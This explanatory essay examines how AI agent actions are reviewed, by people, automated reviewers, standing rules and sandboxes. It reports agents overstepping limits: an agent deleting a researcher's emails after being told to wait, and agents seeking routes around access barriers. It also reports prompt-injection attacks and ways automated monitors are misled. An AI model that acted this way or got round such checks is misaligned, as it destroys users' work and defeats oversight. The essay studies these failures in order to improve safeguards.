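Role separation means that the reviewer does not benefit from approving the action. This removes one motive for careless approval, unless the employer recreates it by setting a target for prompts answered per hour. Users who review their own agents cannot have this separation. For serious actions, an organisation could split the decision. The user would confirm that they wanted the branches deleted, and an employee with no stake in the task would check what else the deletion would affect.

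### Would a second reviewer help?

If two reviewers each catch 65% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 12% of harmful actions get past both, so together they catch 88%. In practice their mistakes will probably overlap, because some harmful actions are harder to spot than others.

Suppose half of the harmful actions are obvious and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are disguised as routine and each reviewer catches 40%. Each reviewer still catches 65% on average. Together, the two reviewers catch 99% of the obvious actions but 64% of the disguised ones, or about 82% overall. An attacker who always used disguised actions would get past both reviewers 36% of the time.

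This calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently. If they read the same false explanation, they may make the same mistake. The second reviewer may defer to the first's approval if they can see it, and the first may check less carefully because somebody else will look later. They would do better if each answered before seeing the other's decision and they had different expertise or sources. One could compare the action with the user's request while the other examined the command and the server's records.

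A second reviewer also adds false alarms if either person can block an action. Two people who each deny 5% of acceptable actions could together deny almost 10%. A second review also doubles the work, so it makes sense to reserve it for actions that nobody can undo.

### Which of these remedies have researchers tested on agents?

Mitchell and colleagues report no trials of their proposals, but other researchers have tested some of these proposals on people who review agents or their plans. More informative approval screens helped volunteers stop more unsafe requests. The questions that Ghosh and colleagues asked about plans had no clear benefit. Yan compared approval of every action with standing rules that users set in advance. These rules resemble the limits on autonomy that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Anthropic planted only one dangerous command per tester, so its experiment measured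 attention but did not test whether planting commands regularly maintains it.

The paper relies on research in psychology and human-computer interaction to support rotation, role separation and regular practice without AI. It argues that these measures can keep working as a reviewer's judgment declines, because they do not depend on that judgment. This is plausible, since a tired reviewer may not notice their own tiredness. An organisation that already plants tests could check whether rotation helps by randomly assigning some teams to rotate and comparing their catch rates with the other teams' rates. With 250 tests in each group and a catch rate near 80%, it could detect a difference of roughly ten percentage points most of the time.

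## When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent should ask for approval when the loss a reviewer is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of asking. The test for whether a reviewer should check an action also works here, with *p* now standing for the chance that the user would not want the action, *d* for the chance that the reviewer would stop it, and *c* for the cost of asking. *L* is still the loss if the action goes ahead. Asking is worthwhile when:

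p × L × d > c

Suppose that one action in 500 is unwanted (*p* = 0.002), that the reviewer stops 13.6% of unwanted actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and that each question costs $2. Asking is then worthwhile if the action could destroy more than about $7,350 worth of work. It prevents an expected loss of $13.60 when $50,000 worth of work is at risk, but only 14 cents when $500 worth is.

Better review lowers the break-even loss. Volunteers who used the best of the four approval screens in the invoice experiment stopped 75.8% of unsafe requests, and at that rate the loss would be about $1,300. However, a fuller screen also takes longer to read, which raises *c*.

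Asking takes the reviewer's time, may leave the agent idle, and may lead the reviewer to refuse something the user wanted. Each prompt also leaves the reviewer with less attention for later ones. If one more prompt lowered the catch rate on each of the next 40 by two percentage points, as can happen in Turan's model of a tiring reviewer, and each of those 40 carried an expected loss of $1, the extra prompt would cost 80 cents in missed problems.

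The rule only compares asking with going ahead, so the agent can end up asking under it even when most of the risk would remain. In the $50,000 example, the expected loss is $100 without a question and $86.40 with one. If the action is worth only $50 to the user, the agent shouldn't take it, even if a reviewer would approve it.

### Estimating the chance and the loss

The value of *p* depends heavily on what counts as unwanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of about 50,000 of the company's own coding tasks. With an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.13% of tasks received a flag for more serious misbehaviour, while almost 20% received a milder flag. The chance and the loss have to describe the same event. If an organisation multiplied the rate of milder flags by the loss from a deleted database, its agents would ask far too often.

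These figures are also averages per task, and a task may contain dozens of actions. A delete command that follows a vague request like "clean up old branches" is much more likely to be unwanted than one the user explicitly requested.

Losses are hard to estimate because they often depend on facts the agent can't check, such as whether a colleague has a copy of a branch. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the browser agent Operator, tested on 100 typical tasks without its safeguards, made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. One was a medication reminder with the wrong date, which might do no harm or might put someone in hospital.

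Rough estimates are often enough to decide whether to ask. In the example above, the $500 action would have to be about 15 times as likely to be unwanted before asking was worthwhile. In many cases, an agent can decide by sorting actions into a few broad bands of loss.

Reversibility matters because *L* is the loss that remains after any recovery. Eight of Operator's 13 mistakes could be fixed within minutes, and the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. Suppose a backup would let the user repair the $50,000 loss for $200, with a 95% chance that someone would notice in time to use it. The expected loss from an unwanted action falls to about $2,700, and asking first would prevent only 73 cents of loss. Making the backup does more good than asking because it works even when the reviewer isn't paying attention.

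### Five points at which a person can decide

A person can also decide before the agent reaches a risky action, or after it.

| Decision point | What one decision covers | Where it works best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | Every future action of one kind | The right answer is always the same | The rule is too broad, or puts off the decision |
| Plan | A whole task | The agent may have misunderstood the request | The agent departs from the plan or finds something unexpected |
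| Each action | One step | The step is serious and its details matter | The reviewer stops reading |
| Live supervision | A stretch of work | Harm builds up slowly enough to interrupt | The harm is done before the person reacts |
| Finished result | All of the work | The user can undo it | The damage is permanent or hard to see |

Approving a whole plan can cost less than approving each step. If reading a plan costs $5 and each prompt costs $2, approving a 20-step plan costs $5, compared with $40 for separate prompts. People also seem to read plans more critically, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. If a plan said "delete the 2025 branches from the shared server", the user could catch a misunderstanding before the agent wrote any command. But the user wouldn't learn from the plan that three of those branches held unmerged work if the agent hadn't looked yet. Plan approval therefore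 works best when the software stops the agent at any serious step that the plan didn't describe.

A standing rule takes even less of the user's time, but the user has to set it without knowing what the agent will need. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that permissions granted at installation suit a phone app because its needs are predictable. An agent, however, works out what data it needs during the task.

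### Operator's three tiers

When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, it matched the type of oversight to the risk.

Operator was supposed to ask the user to confirm actions that changed something in the world, such as buying a product or sending an email. On sensitive sites such as email services, its "watch mode" paused the work whenever the user became inactive or left the page. It was supposed to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions and stock trades. Ordinary steps needed no approval. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes an instruction telling the model not to ask before adding items to a shopping cart.

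These tiers fit the decision rule fairly well. Refusal makes sense when too much risk would remain even after the agent asked, and watch mode makes sense when a task has many small steps and any of them might expose private information.

In a test on 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%, but this requires users to catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. If users caught 59.6%, the share of overreach that people blocked in Yan's experiment when they had to approve each action, the reduction would be about 55%. If they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it would be about 13%.

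OpenAI later built Operator's abilities into ChatGPT's agent mode and kept its confirmations and watch mode. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in at least 99.9% of cases involving financial transactions, high-stakes messages or changes to permissions.

Current OpenAI products still use confirmations. By default, GPT-6 Astra receives a written policy on when to pause for approval, for example before making purchases or sending certain messages. Codex also asks before it uses each app on the user's computer, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*. Users can choose "Always allow" for an app and revoke that permission later.

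### What happens when users write the rules?

Standing rules should reduce the number of prompts without taking control away from the user. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were needed for the tasks the user had set. The other seven overreached, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

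One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group first chose whether to allow, be asked about, or forbid actions in each of Yan's four categories (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information). All other actions ran automatically.

| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Set standing rules |
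|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not clearly save time. All three groups let the agent do most of the necessary actions.

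The model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, so the second group's result depended entirely on how people answered. Screening removed eight harmless prompts per person. The first two groups differed slightly in how much overreach they blocked, but that difference could easily be chance.

The standing rules did so badly mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. Those rules produced prompts for 199 overreach actions, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreach actions they covered, but also 11 actions that the tasks required.

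It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so much more when asked. Some of the comparisons left out the most cautious people, who had chosen "never" for a category and so saw no prompts for it. But the overall result counts every overreach action for every participant, so their absence can't explain it. Even if all 15 automatic actions had been blocked, 54% of the overreach would have gone ahead, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

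Some of the overreach was also arguably welcome. When the agent asked to call the airport and confirm the flight, all 31 people with standing rules who saw the request approved it, as did 88% of those who reviewed every action. People approved 61% of the other overreach prompts with standing rules, 40% with model screening and 32% when they reviewed every action, so the pattern remains. Participants also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had said beforehand an agent should never take. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or the prompt may have made the action seem more reasonable than it was.

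Recruitment was not fully random. After the first 100 submissions, the study recruited more people only for the standing-rules group, which was the smallest. Among the 94 eligible people from the first round, those with standing rules still blocked 25 points less overreach than those who approved everything, so the later recruits did not create the result. But only 16 of the 94 had set standing rules. A group that small would be unusual if people were equally likely to start in each group, and more people may have quit the standing-rules group, which had an extra set-up step.

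The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. It compared three whole designs, so it cannot show that writing rules caused people to approve more. Still, it is a good reason not to treat "ask me first" as a cautious setting. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreach action without blocking any necessary ones, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

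More specific rules might be easier to commit to. A developer might hesitate to forbid all deletions but readily forbid deletions on a shared server. Yan suggests that software could use a user's repeated decisions to propose such rules, for example allowing messages to one familiar recipient but asking about new ones. Before the user chooses "ask", the software could also show examples of the prompts to expect.

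Software could also predict the answers. Wu and colleagues used the choices of 205 people to build a system that predicts whether someone would share a piece of data with an agent's tools. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time when limited to high-confidence predictions. But a system that learns from people's approvals can also learn their mistakes. A system trained on the prompts in Yan's third group, for example, would have learned to allow most of the overreach.

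### An instruction to ask can get lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*). The agent removed hundreds of emails from her inbox anyway, and carried on after she told it to stop. Yue wrote in a post that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

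Yue said the instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when a long session reaches that limit, the software compresses the text so the agent can continue. Yue said her instruction disappeared in the process. She had also deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure she had found them all.

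Afterwards, the agent wrote that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This doesn't fit Yue's explanation, but a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence. The agent then added a "hard rule" to its memory file requiring explicit approval in future. That was another instruction to the model, so it could fail in much the same way.

An enforced pause puts the rule in the runtime instead. The runtime holds any call to delete an email until the user approves that exact deletion through a separate channel. Even if the model loses the instruction or follows an attacker's, the deletion still needs that approval. Yue had asked her agent only for suggestions, so read-only access to the inbox would have been enough.

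In its current guide for developers, OpenAI recommends applying controls in the application as well as in the model's instructions. One of its sample programs checks every click against a list of permitted actions, then checks again just before clicking in case the page has changed. Rechecking would also help after human approval, because a button labelled "save draft" when the user approved the click might be labelled "send" a minute later.

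Instructions are still useful. OpenAI tested its models with and without the written confirmation policy, in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes. The policy reduced the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary users should expect much lower rates, but the tests show that a model sometimes takes harmful actions even when it has been told to ask. A model can also notice risks that a fixed rule would miss, such as an email that is routine for one recipient and disastrous for another.

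An enforced pause covers only the routes its designers thought of, so an agent that can't delete messages through an email tool might delete them through the browser. In another OpenAI test, agents ran into barriers such as "access denied" errors. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. However, most of the situations were low-stakes, and the test left out the product's other safeguards.

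The software must also recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan's experiment used classifications that a researcher had checked. With a "never" rule for each type of action, the model Yan tested to classify actions would have failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked. When the software asked the user about uncertain cases, the share of these tools that could run without review fell only to 11%, because most of the model's errors were confident.

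### What if nobody answers?

A reviewer may not answer right away because they are asleep, in a meeting or working through a queue. If an action is serious enough that the agent has to ask, the agent should not treat silence as approval. Otherwise, an attacker could get a harmful action through by triggering it while the reviewer is asleep.

The agent can usually do useful work while it waits. If the developer has gone home, it could finish the list of branches, check which ones are merged and start another task that doesn't depend on the deletion. It shouldn't keep sending reminders or split the deletion into smaller requests, since both would add to the reviewer's load. It should recheck the branches before running the command, especially after a long wait.

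An organisation can pass an unanswered request to a second reviewer after a set time. That person needs the user's original request and the reason for the delay, and must be able to say they don't know enough to decide. If nobody suitable is available, the action should stay on hold.

For minor actions that the user can undo, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This takes an attentive user almost no effort. But because silence counts as consent, an absent user is protected only if they can still undo the action when they return. Operator's watch mode instead stopped work when the user went away. That is safer on a site full of private messages, but the user loses much of the benefit of delegating the task.

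Sometimes waiting is dangerous. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database might leave it unusable, so it should ask before the first step and have a way to restore the original state if it has to stop. An agent that detects a break-in on a company's network at night may not have time to ask. The company could decide in advance to let the agent disconnect the affected machine, which staff can reverse in the morning, but not wipe it.

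People also need a way to stop an agent that hasn't asked. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility separately from human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. A stop button should halt the runtime directly, because a message to the model is more text for it to interpret. OpenAI advises developers to limit an agent's steps, time or spending. A limit of 20 deletions without new approval would have saved most of Yue's emails, even if she had never looked at her phone.

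## Can another model review most actions instead?

A second model can do most of the routine reviewing for a coding agent. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer stopped far more of the clearly dangerous commands than people did. The reviewer does much worse when an action looks normal and the only question is whether the user authorised it. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer automated reviewers with their coding agents, and both warn that some harmful actions still get through.

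### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode uses rules to decide many actions without a model's review. It automatically allows file reads, code searches and edits to files inside the project. It also applies users' own standing rules, except those broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the automated reviewer, which works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, a slower check looks at the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so few need the step-by-step reasoning, which takes more compute.

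The written policy behind both stages treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this policy, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode blocked Claude from assigning a role with full control of the account.

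A block rarely ends the work, because the agent usually tries something safer. After repeated blocks, the software returns the decision to the person or, if the agent is running unattended, shuts the agent down.

Anthropic published error rates for this design in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
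| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were harmful, the full system would stop about eight of them and block 40 acceptable actions, so about five in six blocks would be unnecessary. That would be intolerable if each unnecessary block interrupted a person, but here the agent usually only has to make one more attempt.

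The 17% is a rough estimate from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because every case came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Anthropic also used the same 52 cases to tune the fast filter, which may make the result look better than it should.

### Remarks that look like permission

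In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The user was referring to that pull request but hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other sessions, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the reviewer took that as consent to the next. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

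The developer could easily have settled these cases, since they know what they meant. But a reviewer that wrongly concludes the developer has consented has no reason to ask. Some of the misses therefore occur where asking the developer would be most useful.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally runs in a sandbox that lets it change project files but not use the network. Codex needs approval only to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends these requests to a separate Codex agent instead of the user.

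One example covers 10,000 agent actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Manual approval of the other 720 would have meant 720 interruptions. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
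|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Those that rules have not already allowed | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| What the automated reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results |
| Blocks before it halts the agent | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| Ordinary work blocked | 0.4% of actions | 0.9% of requests, or 0.07% of all actions |
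| Overreach stopped in the company's own test | 83% of real cases | 90.3% of artificial cases |

The last row can't show which system is better, because artificial cases may be easier or harder than real ones. OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate for requests is as poor a measure of the catch rate as Claude Code users' 97% approval rate.

The companies also made opposite choices about what the automated reviewer reads. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation page, the reviewer doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning, but it does see tool results and can occasionally look things up. This lets it check where a detail came from, which Anthropic's reviewer often can't do. The same access also exposes it to the agent's arguments and to any text an attacker has planted. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, but they don't say whether this exposure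 was the reason. They also say that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

In one outside test of both products, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap comes from the agents rather than their reviewers, because even without a reviewer, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against its agent, while auto mode had almost none to stop.

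Both systems have changed since the spring. Anthropic's automated reviewer now gets more facts about the project, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks before and after some of these changes, and the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not report a new result for the 52 real cases. In October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

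OpenAI's April figures are for a reviewer that ran on GPT-5.4. According to *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of OpenAI's release notes, OpenAI removed that model from Codex on 31 August for users who sign in with ChatGPT, so the reviewer may now run on a different model. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August and lists the system among the protections for its own long-running agents.

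### What would a person add?

A person could still be a useful second check if they noticed what the model missed. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers can show whether people do, because its automated reviewer judged the same planted commands as the testers.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
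| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The automated reviewer alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. Adding the testers' refusals raises the total to 943, or 89.6%. To stop those six extra commands, people would have to answer every prompt that the model would allow. At 30 prompts a session, an invented figure, that is more than 30,000 prompts.

If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, the testers would have stopped about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the model missed. They stopped six (5.2%), so the commands that got past the model were apparently harder for people too. A shortfall this large would be unlikely by chance if every command were different, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, one deceptive command could account for much of the shortfall.

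Even 16 extra catches would have raised the total only to 90.5%. The bigger limitation was that the testers stopped so few commands of any kind. A better reviewer could add much more:

| Share of the 116 missed commands that the person stops | Extra commands stopped | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% (observed) | 6 | 89.6% |
| 13.6% (if mistakes were unrelated) | 16 | 90.5% |
| 50% (invented) | 58 | 94.5% |
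| 75% (invented) | 87 | 97.2% |

An expert who sees only a few serious requests a day might reach the lower rows, but nobody has measured this alongside an automated reviewer. The commands in the experiment were also meant to be obviously dangerous, which favors a model with a list of dangers to look for. The harm from subtler actions may depend on facts that only the user knows. A tester in a throwaway project had no colleague whose branch the agent might delete and no real intention for it to misread.

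### Harm in flagged sessions

Among the flagged sessions that Anthropic graded, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

This comparison is much weaker than the experiment because it covers only sessions that the safety systems flagged. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in ten of them. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions it flagged.

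Users had also chosen their own mode. People may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode lets an agent work for longer, which gives it more opportunities to do damage and could hide some of auto mode's advantage. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Assigning users to a mode at random would remove most of these problems.

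### A test with ambiguous requests

An independent test gave a far less favourable result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they covered and how sensitive the system was. Acceptable targets were close to forbidden ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague had a job with a similar name.

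| | Unauthorised actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the automated reviewer examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were of types that auto mode's rules allow without review by the model. Auto mode missed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions involving branch deletion, which is Anthropic's example of what it is meant to block. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%. On the more sensitive systems, the automated reviewer caught somewhat more unauthorised actions but also blocked far more acceptable ones.

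This is likely because the reviewer receives the user's words and the agent's command, but not the list of jobs and their owners.

The 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues designed their requests to be confusing, whereas Anthropic collected cases from its employees' normal work, and an unauthorised action in the test was not necessarily a serious one. The test used a single agent model, ran each request once and relied on another Claude model to label the actions, although a person agreed with 44 of 50 labels. Its results apply to auto mode as it was in April. The test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. A user who knows which job is theirs has an advantage, but only if the prompt names the job and they read the prompt.

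### Commands that hide their effects

An automated reviewer can also make the mistake that people made with "npm run analyze", because a command doesn't always reveal what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several automated reviewers on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no reviewer. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The researchers used a small OpenAI model as auto mode's reviewer and a Chinese model as the agent, so they didn't test the product as Anthropic sells it.

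Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment with no network access. It records which files the command changed, what it tried to contact and whether it read any passwords, and gives an automated reviewer a summary. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. This reduced harm to 7.8% on the hidden-tool tasks and 6.7% on the broader set.

The summary mattered most for avoiding false alarms. For each dangerous task, Wu and colleagues made a second version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Their reviewer blocked 61.8% of these harmless versions without the summary and only 1.0% with it. A stricter reviewer would not have achieved this, because the two versions look identical until the command runs.

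Caper can't undo anything that happens outside the isolated environment. It could show in advance what a script would do to a developer's files, but it couldn't test a deletion on the team's server and then reverse it.

### Limits that need no reviewer

A sandbox can prevent some kinds of harm without anyone judging the action. It applies the same limits to the 200th command as to the first, and a persuasive explanation doesn't change them. Sandboxing also reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Ji and colleagues. In OpenAI's illustration, the sandbox handled 93% of the actions without sending them to the automated reviewer.

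The right limits depend on the work. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes defaults that let the agent write inside the project but not change certain settings. The defaults also let it read most other files on the machine, because programming tools need them, and some of those files may contain passwords. Cutting off the network prevents the agent from uploading them directly, but also from downloading software it needs. The agent can still damage the project, and harmful code planted there could later run outside the sandbox.

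In the branches example, a sandbox with no network access would stop the deletion on the shared server, whatever the agent thought the developer meant. But an agent that must also send finished code to that server needs access to it, and then a person or a model must again judge which commands are acceptable.

Sandboxes can also fail. GitLab, which makes a platform for software teams, warns that if its sandbox can't start, the agent's job runs without it and logs only a warning. A newer setting makes the job fail instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from an incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

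### Which decisions should stay with people?

The case against routine human approval is strong for coding agents. People stop few of the dangerous commands hidden among harmless ones, and add little protection when a model is already screening commands. In Yan's experiment, screening by a model cut the number of prompts people had to review from 18 to 10, with no clear loss of protection.

The main worry about handing the rest to a model is that models may share blind spots. In March, auto mode's reviewer ran on a Claude model, and OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent. Trębacz and colleagues argue that separating the roles helps, because the working agent is under pressure to finish the task and the reviewer is not. That removes a motive for approving too much, but it doesn't give the reviewer knowledge that both models lack. A model's mistake can also recur in every session where the same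 situation comes up, whereas 1,000 people will not all be careless about the same command. But a company can correct a model for everyone at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's tests, which it can't do with human reviewers.

Accountability is a separate reason to involve people. Nobody can dismiss a model or make it compensate a customer for a lost database. But if Sterz and colleagues are right, a person who clicks "allow" without understanding the command isn't meaningfully responsible for the outcome either. Accountability therefore justifies giving a named person a few decisions that they have the time and knowledge to make, but not asking them about every test run.

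Anthropic similarly recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on), even in the article that reports how badly the testers did. In March, it wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of such systems. This advice is consistent with the experiment only if people review a rare, serious change more carefully than a stream of routine commands. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

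The remaining difficulty is picking out those decisions. One option is to replace the slower check with a person who reviews everything that auto mode's fast filter flags. At Anthropic's error rates, this would produce about 850 prompts for every 10,000 ordinary actions. To stop as much overreach as the slower check does, the person would have to refuse 89% of the harmful actions that the filter flags. In the invoice experiment, volunteers using the best of the four approval screens refused 75.8%, and they had far fewer prompts to answer.

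Fixed rules are more promising when people can name the serious actions in advance. Anthropic lets users write "ask" rules, and no mode, including auto mode, automatically approves an action that matches one. A developer could leave routine commands to the automated reviewer but still require their own approval for any deletion on the shared server.

Anthropic's Claude Code team divides the work this way when it reviews finished code. According to @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, a Japanese summary of a post Anthropic published in October 2026, models review every change and a classifier then rates its risk. Low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation, need no human approval. Ordinary product changes need one person's approval, and the riskiest need two. Between June and September, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by over 40%.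 Better models or better tests could explain some of that improvement. A team can reverse a bad code change more easily than it can recover a deleted branch, so anyone applying these tiers to an agent's live actions would need to send a larger share of those actions to people.
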